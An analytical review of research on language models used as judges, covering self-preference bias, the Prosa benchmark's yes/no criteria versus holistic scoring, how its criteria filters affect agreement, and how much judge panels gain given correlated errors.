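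Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to remove quality differences in advance. They had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and kept only pairs whose average scores were within a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Twenty other models then chose between their own answer and one of supposedly equal quality. They counted how often a model picked its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it picked a designated answer when both came from other models. Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three showed no clear preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest figure, at 31 points, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the lowest, at −23.

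The subtraction is meant to cancel a judge's general preferences, but it only partly does. A judge that favors long answers and also writes them will often pick its own. When it compares other models' answers, the designated answer is equally likely to be the shorter or the longer one, so the baseline doesn't include the same advantage. Some of the 31 points could therefore reflect a preference for a style that LongCat shares with other models.

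In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed differences in writing style by having ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. All ten models then scored the selections without knowing which model had made them. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher scores on average. Chae and colleagues then adjusted for each judge's severity and each selection's quality, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. The average self-preference after these changes was 0.003 points on a seven-point scale. They also found no significant effect in a second analysis that included all ten judges.

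Self-preference can average near zero even when individual judges have strong biases in opposite directions. In that second analysis, it varied between judges with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points, depending on the quality being judged. A leaderboard usually has one judge, so that judge's own bias matters more to readers than the average over ten. Findings about one model also don't carry over well to the next. Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured itself in one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured others in another, and Claude Sonnet 5 ranked itself higher but scored itself lower in a third. It would therefore be unsafe to apply a correction from one of these papers to a new judge.

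Getting judges to agree will make a ranking stable, whether or not they have good reasons for the extra credit they give, but it may also make the ranking worse. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to pull ten judges' ratings towards their shared average, and tested it on 100 new prompts that people had also graded. One version, which had no information about the judges' own answers, cut the spread between judges by 66%, but the average correlation with human ratings fell from 0.65 to 0.51. A version that had this information cut the spread slightly less, by 63%, but raised the correlation to 0.81.

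## One experiment that changed only the scoring method

In *Prosa*, Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) tested whether yes/no criteria make judges agree by having three judges grade the same answers twice, changing only the scoring method. The answers came from 16 candidates across 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Most of the team works at Maritaca AI, a Brazilian company that trains the Sabiá language models, and the rest work at Jusbrasil, a legal information service. They concluded that splitting the judgement into yes/no criteria matters more than the choice of judge model.

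### How Prosa works

The conversations come from WildChat, the collection of real users' chats that WildBench also drew on. From 3.2 million logs, the team kept Portuguese conversations from Brazil, at most one per IP address, which left 3,889. They then removed very short and very long conversations, near-duplicates, easy tasks and requests too unclear to grade, and drew 1,000 at random from the remaining 1,355. About half have more than one user turn. Information seeking is the largest of the eleven topics, at 23%, and the others include coding, maths, creative writing and advice.

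GPT-5.2 wrote the 12,920 criteria, about 13 per conversation. For each conversation, it received the history, the latest request and three reference answers, which came from Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and GPT-5.2 itself. Its instructions were a Portuguese translation of a prompt by Shen and colleagues, which requires pass/fail tests that each check one thing and contain any fact the judge will need. For example, a criterion should test whether the answer gives Canada's capital as Ottawa, not just whether it names the capital.

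That requirement alone could make judges agree more. A weak judge and a strong one can both check an answer for the word "Ottawa", even if only the strong one would have noticed a wrong capital unaided. But if GPT-5.2 puts a wrong fact in a criterion, every judge will mark down correct answers.

The judges were GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash and Sabiá-4. Each judge reads the conversation, one candidate's answer and the full list of criteria in a single prompt, then returns a yes or no for each criterion. Shen and colleagues had put one criterion in each prompt. Grading the whole list at once is cheaper because the judge reads the conversation only once, but its overall opinion of the answer may then influence each verdict. Psychologists call this a halo effect in people. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used separate prompts in its main runs to avoid it.

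A candidate's score is the percentage of all criteria in the benchmark that it passes, the same formula as in InFoBench. A conversation therefore counts for more if GPT-5.2 wrote more criteria for it.

For the holistic comparison, the judges used WB-Score, the 1-to-10 method from WildBench. Following a prompt by Lin and colleagues, the judge writes an analysis, lists strengths and weaknesses, and then gives a score. The prompt describes each band of scores in words. For example, 5 or 6 means a fair answer with problems such as factual errors, and 7 or 8 means a good answer with room for improvement. The judge also sees a checklist, with instructions not to limit its assessment to it.

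### Rank agreement under the three protocols

Malaquias Junior and colleagues compared holistic scoring with yes/no criteria, before and after filtering those criteria. Five filters removed 35% of the criteria, leaving 8,408 across 981 conversations. The table gives the average Spearman correlation over the three pairs of judges, and the number of candidates given the same rank by both judges in the pair that agreed least. The last column is calculated from these figures.

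| Protocol | Average Spearman correlation | Identical ranks in the worst pair | Squared rank differences, summed over all three pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic scoring | 0.986 | 7 of 16 | 28 |
| Criteria, unfiltered | 0.998 | 14 of 16 | 4 |
| Criteria, filtered | 1.000 | 16 of 16 | 0 |

With 16 candidates, the Spearman formula reduces to ρ = 1 − D/680, where D is the sum of squared rank differences. D is always even, so only one total fits each rounded average.

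The holistic judges already agreed on about 96% of comparisons between candidates, even though the worst pair of judges gave only seven of the 16 candidates identical ranks. A swap between two neighbours adds 2 to D, so the total of 28 is equivalent to 14 swaps, out of 360 comparisons (three pairs of judges, with 120 pairs of candidates each). In the worst pair, at least one of the nine candidates with different ranks must have been two or more places apart, because separate swaps between neighbours always move an even number of candidates.

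With unfiltered criteria, the total of 4 leaves only one possibility: two judges produced identical rankings, and the third swapped one pair of neighbours. Almost all of the improvement therefore came with the switch to criteria, and filtering corrected a single swap. The switch didn't work by spreading the candidates out, either. The average gap between neighbours was 2.24 points under holistic scoring and 2.22 with unfiltered criteria. (It grew by 47% only after filtering.)

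Holistic judges disagreed much more in the experiments by Ayyagari and by Han and Kim than in Prosa, with some pairs of judges reversing a fifth or more of all comparisons. One likely reason is that Prosa's candidates differ so widely in ability. They range from small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters up to GPT-5.2, and almost any judge will put GPT-5.2 above Qwen2.5-7B. These easy pairs raise the Spearman correlation under every protocol and left little disagreement for the criteria to remove.

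### The dispute over first place

The holistic judges disagreed about the winner. Gemini 3 Flash put Gemini 3 Pro first, while GPT-4.1 and Sabiá-4 put GPT-5.2 first. Two of the three judges therefore chose a model from their own developer, which is consistent with family preference. Sabiá-4 had no known close relative near the top, but *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (Laitz, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) doesn't name the general-purpose base model that was trained further on Portuguese and Brazilian legal text to make it.

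With filtered criteria, all three judges ranked GPT-5.2 first, GPT-5 Mini second and Gemini 3 Pro third. Gemini 3 Flash ranked Gemini 3 Pro, a model from its own family, two places lower with GPT-5.2's criteria than with overall scores. The published scores come from Sabiá-4.

| Rank | Candidate | Score | Lead over the next candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-5.2 | 88.6 | 3.8 |
| 2 | GPT-5 Mini | 84.8 | 1.0 |
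| 3 | Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8 | 3.7 |
| 4 | Qwen3-235B | 80.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | 78.8 | 2.5 |
| 6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.3 | 1.5 |
| 7 | GPT-4.1 | 74.8 | 0.9 |
| 8 | Qwen3-30B | 73.9 | 3.7 |
| 9 | Sabiá-4 | 70.2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 Mini | 67.7 | 3.1 |
| 11 | Qwen3-4B | 64.6 | 4.1 |
| 12 | Sabiá-3.1 | 60.5 | 5.5 |
| 13 | GPT-4o | 55.0 | 0.5 |
| 14 | GPT-4o Mini | 54.5 | 8.1 |
| 15 | Qwen2.5-14B | 46.4 | 3.1 |
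| 16 | Qwen2.5-7B | 43.3 | – |

BRACEval, another test from the same company, puts some of these models in a different order. Its judge compares each model's answers in 150 Portuguese conversations with GPT-4o's. Laitz and colleagues reported win rates of 68% to 71% for Gemini 3 Pro and 59% to 60% for GPT-5.2, depending on how much reasoning each model did. Sabiá-4's win rate was 54% and GPT-4.1's was 50%, whereas GPT-4.1 is 4.6 points ahead of Sabiá-4 on Prosa. With 150 conversations, the difference between two win rates has a standard error of up to about 5.8 points, so chance could easily explain Sabiá-4's lead and might explain Gemini 3 Pro's. The two tests also use different prompts. Still, the agreement among three judges on Prosa doesn't settle which model is better at Portuguese conversation.

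### What identical ranks establish

For this set of answers and criteria, any of the three judges would have produced the same leaderboard. All three agreed even on the order of the five pairs of neighbours that were within 1.5 points of each other by Sabiá-4's scores.

Three of those close pairs include a judge. Gemini 3 Flash is 1.3 points behind Qwen3-235B, while GPT-4.1 is 1.5 points behind Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.9 ahead of Qwen3-30B. In Dubois and colleagues' AlpacaEval figures, Mistral Large gave itself about 3.3 points more than expected. If Gemini 3 Flash had favoured itself that much on Prosa, it would probably have ranked itself above Qwen3-235B, but it didn't. This is some of the best evidence in the study that criteria can limit self-preference. It would be stronger if the paper also gave each judge's holistic score for its own answers, since some of these judges may not have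 favoured themselves under holistic scoring either.

The judge-candidate interaction remained even though the ranks were identical. As a judge, Sabiá-4 gave scores from 43.3 to 88.6, a spread of 45.3 points. The average spread for the three judges is 48.9, so the other two must average about 50.7. Judges that differed only in leniency would all have the same spread, so these judges still give some candidates relatively more credit than other judges do. The differences were too small, or too evenly graded from the top candidate to the bottom, to change the order.

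The judges also disagreed on nearly 22,000 individual verdicts. All three gave the same verdict on the other 83.8% of combinations of candidate and filtered criterion. If GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash passed about as many criteria as Sabiá-4 did (69%), this corresponds to a kappa of about 0.75, which is good agreement. These disagreements must have largely cancelled out within each candidate's total or affected all candidates in much the same way.

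### Whether the order would recur

Malaquias Junior and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and some leads are very small. For example, GPT-4o beats GPT-4o Mini by half a point. That lead is at least twice its standard error only if the standard error is 0.25 points or less. With 981 conversations, this means the difference between the two models' scores on a single conversation must have a standard deviation of at most 0.25 × √981, or about 7.8 points.

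A standard deviation of 7.8 points is implausibly small. The average conversation has 8.6 criteria after filtering, so changing one verdict moves its score by almost 12 points. For the standard deviation to be 7.8, the two models would need identical scores on more than half of the conversations and could differ by only one criterion on the rest. Both models fail about 45% of the criteria, so they have plenty of room to differ by more. A standard deviation of 25 points is only a guess, but it is more realistic and would give a standard error of 0.8. The other four leads of 1.5 points or less would then be uncertain too.

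Agreement among the judges doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because all three graded the same answers. If the sample happened to include a few more requests that suit GPT-4o, it would score higher with all three judges, and that advantage might vanish in another sample. The filters also used these judges' verdicts on these candidates to decide which criteria to keep, so the perfect agreement after filtering isn't a test on fresh data. The unfiltered result, with its one swap, doesn't have this problem.

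The study also covers only Portuguese. Malaquias Junior and colleagues reasonably conjecture that the effect carries over to other languages, since combining many qualities into one number is no easier in English.

### Decomposition or a shared standard

The claim that decomposition matters more than the judge means that changing the scoring method changes a ranking more than changing the judge does. Malaquias Junior and colleagues measured the effect of changing the judge under each protocol. They didn't report the correlation between a judge's holistic ranking and the same judge's ranking by criteria, which would measure the effect of changing the scoring method. Their figures support the narrower claim that judges agreed more when they used the criteria.

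It isn't clear that splitting up the judgement was the cause, because several other things also changed. The yes/no prompt by Shen and colleagues tells the judge to apply only the stated criterion and ignore its own opinions and outside knowledge, while the WildBench prompt invites the judge to look beyond the checklist. The WildBench prompt also asks for a written analysis before the score, while the yes/no prompt asks only for the verdict.

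The biggest uncertainty is which checklist, if any, the holistic judges saw. Malaquias Junior and colleagues say that their holistic protocol reproduces WB-Score, which includes a checklist, but they don't specify the one they used. If the holistic judges saw GPT-5.2's criteria, sharing a list was not enough for full agreement, and something about the yes/no protocol produced it. If they saw no list, or a different one, the criteria may have helped simply by giving every judge the same definition of a good answer.

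Other experiments suggest that a shared definition matters a lot. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical research questions, first had judges score answers on a few abstract dimensions. It then gave every judge the same fixed list of five to eight criteria per question, and the Spearman correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82. *OpenBioRQ* credits the fixed list, but the change also split the judgement into smaller parts, so the experiment can't show which of the two raised the correlation. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) provides a closer comparison. Its judge passed 95.8% of correct reports when given six checks as a yes/no list, and 97.9% when given the same checks as a paragraph to read as a whole.

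*Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared judges that split the candidate's answer into claims with judges that used a holistic rubric, keeping the model, the inputs and the level of detail in the instructions the same. Judges decided whether a reference text fully supported an answer, partly supported it or didn't support it. An answer that left out part of the reference counted as only partly supported. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with long answers, the claim-by-claim judges were 7 to 16 points less accurate than the holistic ones, because they could confirm every claim in an incomplete answer without noticing what was missing. A second dataset gave the same result with smaller differences, but on a third, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, checking claim by claim worked at least as well.

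Judges were more accurate on ASQA when they split the reference, rather than the answer, into parts and checked whether the answer contained each one. Their accuracy was then 12 to 21 points higher than with the holistic rubric. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst of three judges was 23 points when they split the answer, 15 with the holistic rubric and 11 when they split the reference.

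Prosa's method is closer to splitting the reference, since GPT-5.2 wrote its criteria after reading three strong answers. So Zhang's results are compatible with a real benefit from Prosa's criteria, but they suggest the benefit depends on what the list contains. Splitting a judgement into parts can also make judges disagree more. However, Zhang's task was much narrower than grading open-ended chat, and even this comparison was not perfectly matched, because the holistic prompt mentioned completeness and the main prompt for splitting the answer did not.

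### The model that wrote the criteria came first

GPT-5.2 wrote the criteria after reading its own answer, and then finished first. Its criteria may describe things that it tends to include and other models tend to leave out. All three judges would then reward GPT-5.2 for including them, and this shared bias would look like agreement. Gemini 3 Pro also supplied reference answers and finished third.

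Related research gives some reason to take this seriously. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025), Xu, Agrawal and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test, translate one another's texts and grade the results. On average, each model ranked itself first. When an unrelated scoring program did the grading, each model still ranked 0.09 to 0.24 places higher (out of three) on its own texts than on texts by the other two. *Silencer* (2025) also found that models generally do better on benchmarks they create themselves.

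The parallel with Prosa is loose, because real users wrote Prosa's requests and GPT-5.2 wrote only the criteria. Xu and colleagues also worked mostly with languages such as Bemba and Aymara, in which models have less training text and write more repetitively. They found less bias in languages where models are fluent. Two of Prosa's three holistic judges had already put GPT-5.2 first, so its win doesn't need a special explanation. Gemini 3 Pro's fall from first to third with the Gemini judge is harder to interpret. The criteria may have removed the judge's preference for its own model family, or they may have introduced a preference for OpenAI's models.

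Human graders could help settle this, but Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a human comparison on Prosa for future work. Shen and colleagues found that a judge can agree with people less often when it uses criteria. They tested criteria written from sample answers without the later refinement steps, which Prosa also skipped. On a large set of human preferences, GPT-4o chose the answer that people preferred 64.7% of the time with these criteria, 67.1% with none, and 73.7% with criteria that had been refined and reweighted. Prosa has its own filters, so the result may not carry over, but criteria that make judges agree more with each other could still make them agree slightly less with people.

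### Experiments that would isolate decomposition

To find out which change mattered, researchers could have the same judges grade the same answers under six conditions, writing the same amount of analysis in each.

| Condition | What the judge uses | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Plain score | Its own idea of quality | One score |
| Guided score | The criteria as guidance, plus anything else it finds relevant | One score |
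| Strict score | The criteria and nothing else | One estimate of the share met |
| Joint verdicts | The criteria and nothing else | A yes or no for each, in one reply |
| Separate verdicts | One criterion at a time | A yes or no in each reply |
| Own criteria | Criteria that the judge wrote itself | A yes or no for each, in one reply |

Comparing the plain score with the guided one measures the value of showing the judge the list of criteria, and comparing the guided score with the strict one measures the effect of forbidding other considerations. The strict score and the joint verdicts use the same criteria and instructions, so they differ only in whether the judge gives one overall score or a yes/no verdict on each criterion. If agreement is already high with the strict score, the yes/no format adds little. Separate verdicts would reveal any halo effect from putting the whole list in one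 prompt.

Judges that write their own criteria still break the judgement into parts, but they no longer share a standard. If they disagree about as much as judges that give plain scores, the agreement between judges in Prosa probably came from their shared list of criteria. Having Gemini 3 Pro and a Qwen model each write a full set of criteria would also show whether the model that writes the criteria tends to rank first.

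Some useful checks need no new grading. Researchers could draw 1,000 conversations at random from Prosa's 1,000, allowing repeats, and recalculate all three judges' rankings from the existing verdicts. Repeating this several thousand times would show how often the judges agree on all 16 places and how often GPT-4o stays ahead of GPT-4o Mini. Researchers could also choose filters using half of the conversations and measure agreement on the other half. A new set of candidates with similar scores would be a harder test than either, because small differences between judges would be enough to change the order.

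## What filtering criteria and pooling judges add

In Prosa, filtering deleted 4,512 of the 12,920 criteria. This corrected a single swap between neighbouring candidates and widened the average gap between neighbours by 47%, the study's other headline figure. How much these results mean depends on which criteria the team deleted and how it chose them.

### Prosa's five filters

Malaquias Junior and colleagues ran the filters after all three judges had graded all 16 candidates. They give no examples of deleted criteria, so the examples below are invented. Suppose a user asks for a short, firm letter to a landlord about a leaking roof.

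| Filter | What it removes | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | A criterion that all 16 candidates pass | The letter mentions the leak |
| Impossible | A criterion that all 16 candidates fail | The letter gives the date the leak began (the user never said) |
| Misaligned | A criterion that the two top-scoring candidates fail and the lowest-scoring one passes | The letter has fewer than 80 words |
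| Unstable | A criterion whose verdict changes when the same judge grades again | The tone is firm but not hostile |
| Empty question | A conversation with no criteria left | A request to correct one misspelt word, where every criterion was trivial |

The first three filters follow the majority of the three judges, so one dissenting judge can't keep a criterion from being deleted. For the fourth, GPT-4.1 graded Qwen3-30B three times at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick the most likely next word and should make its output almost identical each time. The team deleted any criterion whose verdict changed between runs.

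That check catches only some unreliable criteria. If a judge gives its less common verdict with probability p on each run, three runs disagree with probability 3p(1 − p). A criterion therefore passes the check 25% of the time if the judge is equally likely to give either verdict, and 73% of the time if the judge gives the less common verdict in 10% of runs. A criterion can also be clear-cut for Qwen3-30B and borderline for another candidate.

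The fifth filter dropped 19 conversations, but it can't have changed any score, because Prosa divides the total number of passes by the total number of criteria, and a conversation without criteria adds nothing to either.

None of the five filters removes a criterion because the judges disagree about it. This is surprising in a study of agreement between judges, and the effect is visible in the results.

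### Wider gaps without more information

Malaquias Junior and colleagues report two measures of how well the benchmark separates candidates: the average gap between neighbours and the spread from first to last. These are one measure. The 15 gaps between 16 candidates add up to the spread, so the average gap is always the spread divided by 15. It was 33.3/15 = 2.22 points before filtering and 48.9/15 = 3.26 after. (This calculation and those that follow use the published figures but do not appear in the paper.)

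Deleting criteria on which every candidate gets the same verdict automatically widens the gaps between their scores. Suppose one candidate passes 70 of 100 criteria and another passes 60, including 35 that every candidate passes. Without those 35, the two candidates pass 35 and 25 of the remaining 65, or 53.8% and 38.5%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15.4. The lead is still ten criteria, and the standard error of the gap grows by the same factor as the gap itself, so the ranking is no more certain than before.

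Filtering cut Prosa's list from 12,920 criteria to 8,408, a factor of 1.54. If the best and worst candidates had passed equal numbers of the deleted criteria, the spread would have grown by 54%, to 51.2 points, but it grew by 47%. The best candidate's lead over the worst fell from about 4,300 passes to about 4,110, so only about 190 passes of that lead came from the 4,512 deleted criteria. That is a lead of 4 points on the deleted criteria, compared with 49 points on those that were kept.

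The misaligned filter cannot explain that small loss, since misaligned criteria count against the top candidate and deleting them widens the spread. One possible source is the unstable filter. Another is the majority rule, because two judges may pass every candidate on a criterion while the third fails a few weak ones, and deleting the criterion then loses the third judge's distinctions.

The share of verdicts on which all three judges agreed fell from 87.6% to 83.8%. The share among the deleted criteria was therefore

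(0.876 × 12,920 − 0.838 × 8,408) / 4,512 = 0.947.

The filters deleted 35% of the criteria but only 15% of the disputed verdicts. As Malaquias Junior and colleagues acknowledge, they mostly removed verdicts on which the judges already agreed.

Deleting criteria on which every candidate gets the same verdict can't change any judge's ranking, so the last two matching ranks must have come from other deletions. The majority rule could have produced them. If GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash pass all 16 candidates on some criterion and Sabiá-4 fails three, deleting it removes Sabiá-4's three fails and leaves the other two judges' rankings unchanged. Enough deletions like that would bring a dissenting judge's ranking into agreement with the others without making any judge more reliable. The paper gives only a total for the filters, but the team released the filter outcomes with its code, so a count for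 each filter should be easy to produce.

### Criteria chosen by the ranking they support

The same three judges and 16 candidates were used both to select the criteria and to demonstrate the agreement. The misaligned filter is the most worrying part because it removes evidence against the existing ranking.

The filter's effect is easiest to see on criteria that measure nothing. If every candidate passes or fails each criterion by coin toss, then on one criterion in eight the top two candidates fail and the bottom one passes, and the filter deletes it. The top candidate now passes 4/7 of the remaining criteria (57%) and the bottom one 3/7 (43%). Both passed half before, so the filter alone created the 14-point gap. In Prosa the effect is probably far smaller, because the top two candidates pass 89% and 85% of the surviving criteria, and there can't be many that both fail.

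A criterion can also be right when it contradicts the ranking. In the invented example, the user asked for a short letter. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Mini both write long ones while Qwen2.5-7B keeps to 60 words, the 80-word criterion correctly marks down two strong models, but the filter deletes it. Malaquias Junior and colleagues froze the surviving list so that later models take the same test, so a new model that writes concisely gets no credit for keeping this letter short. The frozen list also omits the "impossible" criteria, some of which later models might have met.

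A proper test of the selection needs new candidates and new judges. Holding back some conversations would test the filtering rules in general, but not the choice of particular criteria, since each criterion belongs to one conversation. A first version could use Prosa's existing verdicts:

1. Sort the 16 candidates by score and deal them alternately into two groups of eight.
2. Apply the filters using only the verdicts on the first group.
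3. Compare the three judges' scores for the second group on the surviving criteria, on the full list, and on random lists as short as the filtered one.
4. Repeat with many other splits.

Rank correlation is a coarse measure with only eight candidates, so measuring the judge-candidate interaction directly would be better. The full version of the test would add two judges that were not used in the filtering. If the filtered list improves agreement more than the random lists do only for the judges and candidates used to select it, the gain came from the selection.

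### Splitting criteria instead of deleting them

Prosa borrowed its prompts from recursive rubric decomposition (RRD), the method that Shen and colleagues published in February 2026, but left out the recursion. In RRD, a model starts with eight sample answers and proposes criteria. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones. For example, it would split "mentions the leak" into criteria about where the leak is, what damage it has done and what the tenant wants from the landlord.

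Two filters then run on the result. One deletes criteria that favour an answer from Llama 3 8B over one from GPT-4o, on the assumption that the stronger model usually writes the better answer. The other uses a model to delete overlapping criteria. The cycle stops after 15 rejected proposals. By then, the average list has grown from 7.4 criteria to about 20.

Finally, RRD adjusts the weights so that criteria which rise and fall together don't count twice. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores, the weights are proportional to Σ^(−1/2) times a vector of ones. For example, suppose three criteria have equal variance, two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent. The two correlated criteria each get a weight of 1/√1.9, or 0.73, and the third gets 1, so the correlated pair counts for about one and a half criteria.

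The table shows how often each judge picked the right answer on JudgeBench and how often it picked the answer people preferred in a larger set of votes from Chatbot Arena.

| Criteria | GPT-4o, JudgeBench | GPT-4o, human votes | Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | Llama 3.1 405B, human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 | 57.4 | 66.9 |
| Written from sample answers | 66.8 | 64.7 | 56.0 | 65.9 |
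| Split and filtered | 70.0 | 71.2 | 61.1 | 68.2 |
| Split, filtered and reweighted | 73.3 | 73.7 | 64.8 | 70.9 |

Splitting and filtering the criteria added between 2.3 and 6.5 points, and reweighting them added another 2.5 to 3.7. The JudgeBench figures come from only 350 pairs, so a difference of 3.2 points is 11 pairs, but the human votes cover about 10,200. Shen and colleagues varied the stopping rule and the sample answers but not the filters, so it isn't clear how much the filters contributed. When Llama 3.1 8B replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as one of the two models writing the sample answers, GPT-4o's accuracy with the split and filtered criteria fell from 70.0% to 54.3%, slightly worse than with no criteria.

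These gains in accuracy didn't bring the two judges closer together. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o and Llama differed in accuracy by 1.8 points without criteria and by 8.5 points with the full method. Each model seems to have written its own criteria, so this result is only weak evidence about judges that share a list of criteria.

Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that their misalignment filter, on which Prosa's is based, can go wrong where people prefer caution, brevity or an admission of uncertainty. They recommend switching it off for such qualities or checking against several strong models.

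### Deleting what judges dispute

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, do what Prosa's filters don't: they delete criteria that judges apply inconsistently. Each criterion gets a score,

(1 + number of answers on which all judges agree) / (2 + number of answers graded),

and at the strictest setting it needs 0.80 to survive. If the judges grade 16 answers and agree on 14, the score is 15/18, or 0.83, and the criterion stays. If they agree on 13, it is 0.78 and the criterion goes. Prosa's surviving criteria average 13.4 unanimous verdicts out of 16, right at the boundary, so this rule would probably delete a large share of them.

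Requiring judges to agree on every answer before keeping a criterion would be simpler but far too strict. If three judges each make independent mistakes on 5% of answers, all three agree on any one answer with probability 0.95³ + 0.05³ = 0.8575, and on all 16 answers with probability 0.8575¹⁶, or about 9%. The rule would discard about eleven of every twelve good criteria, and with 32 answers it would discard almost all of them.

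On two sets of financial research tasks, the 0.80 threshold kept 46% and 42% of the criteria and raised kappa from 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.97. But language models produced the reference labels, and criteria on which models agree will naturally match labels from a model. The result on JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks, is more telling because its labels came from humans. Kappa there rose from 0.604 to 0.743, though Chen, Sun and colleagues don't report how many of the criteria the threshold kept.

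Even there, a criterion's agreement score only weakly predicted whether the judges matched people on it, with a correlation of 0.13, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 on the financial tasks. The judges also passed 56% to 63% of criteria, while the human graders passed 47%. Filtering by agreement can't remove leniency that all the judges share, because judges who all pass a criterion too easily still agree on it.

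The method then ranks the remaining criteria by how well they separate candidates. In its simplest form, a criterion that a share p of candidates pass scores p(1 − p), which is 0.25 if half of them pass, 0.06 if 15 out of 16 do, and zero if all or none do. Prosa's trivial and impossible filters remove only the criteria that score zero. On one set of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen with a fuller version of this measure reproduced a reference ranking as well as 131 random ones. The reference ranking came from a separate half of the criteria, so no criterion was compared with a ranking it had helped produce, but both halves used the same judges and candidates.

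*From Structure to Validity* (2026) moves the check to an earlier stage. When a criterion can be split in several ways, two judges try each version on six sample answers, and the method favours versions on which the judges agree and whose parts don't duplicate one another. This could make a vague criterion usable where CalibratedRubric would delete it. The drawback of deletion is that it will remove tests of tone more often than word limits, even if the user cared mostly about tone.

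### What a vote can cancel

Prosa uses its three judges together only to choose criteria, and its published scores come from one judge. The alternative is a panel, in which several judges grade every answer and a vote or an average determines the result.

The case for panels goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. With nine judges it is 0.98. If the judges are still each right 80% of the time but all misjudge the same 15% of answers, and their other mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right only 84% of the time, and no panel can do better than 85%.

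For averages, the formula for combining criteria applies again, with judges in place of criteria. If K judges' errors have an average correlation r, a panel of K reduces the error variance as much as this number of independent judges would:

effective number = K / (1 + (K − 1) × r).

As K grows, this approaches 1/r. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand judges are worth no more than two and a half.

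### How many independent judges a panel contains

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured this for nine models from seven developers, using four tests. Three used short language puzzles, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each puzzle, and the majority label counted as correct. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two answers.

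| Test | Panel of nine (% correct) | Best single judge (% correct) | Prediction for independent judges (% correct) | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 | 2.18 |
| SNLI | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 | 2.35 |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 | 2.48 |
| RewardBench | 92.7 | 95.5 | 99.5 | 1.99 |

On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.18 independent ones (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391)). All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 puzzles, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. Five judges were enough to reach 90% of the panel's effective number. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456. More sophisticated ways of combining votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges, even when they used the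 correct labels.

Even when all nine judges gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The unanimous verdicts in Prosa, which come from only three judges, can't be assumed to be correct either.

Choosing judges from different developers had limited benefit. In Kohli's panel, errors were only slightly more correlated between models from the same developer than between models from different developers. The three most similar pairs, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each combined models from different developers. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product data for online shops, found a clearer difference, with error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones.

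Yet the SynthAVE panel beat every one of its members, while Kohli's barely matched or lost to its best member. The effective number doesn't fully explain this difference because it ignores how much the judges differ in skill. A vote counts the weakest judge as much as the strongest, so a panel is most useful when its members are about equally good or when nobody knows which is best. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was 4.5 points more accurate than its average member and 7.6 points more accurate than its worst. Finding the best judge takes human labels, which people hope to avoid by using a model. Kohli points out that an influential 2024 proposal for panels, by Verga and colleagues, compared them with the average judge.

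Two other studies favour pooling judges, but they measure different things. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) found that the average of ten judges explained 50% of the variation in preference scores, against 35% for the best single judge. But each judge graded a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity, so the average also covered more qualities, and the "human" preferences came from a language model playing 14 characters. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that panels improved consistency by up to 15%. It counted verdicts that change with the order of the answers and preferences that are circular, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, so a judge could score well and still be wrong. Having a single judge write its own criteria first reduced the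 two kinds of inconsistency by about as much, 16% and 11%.

Adding votes from the same model does very little. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. This is a poor test of voting, though, because adding independent votes from a judge that is usually wrong would lower accuracy.

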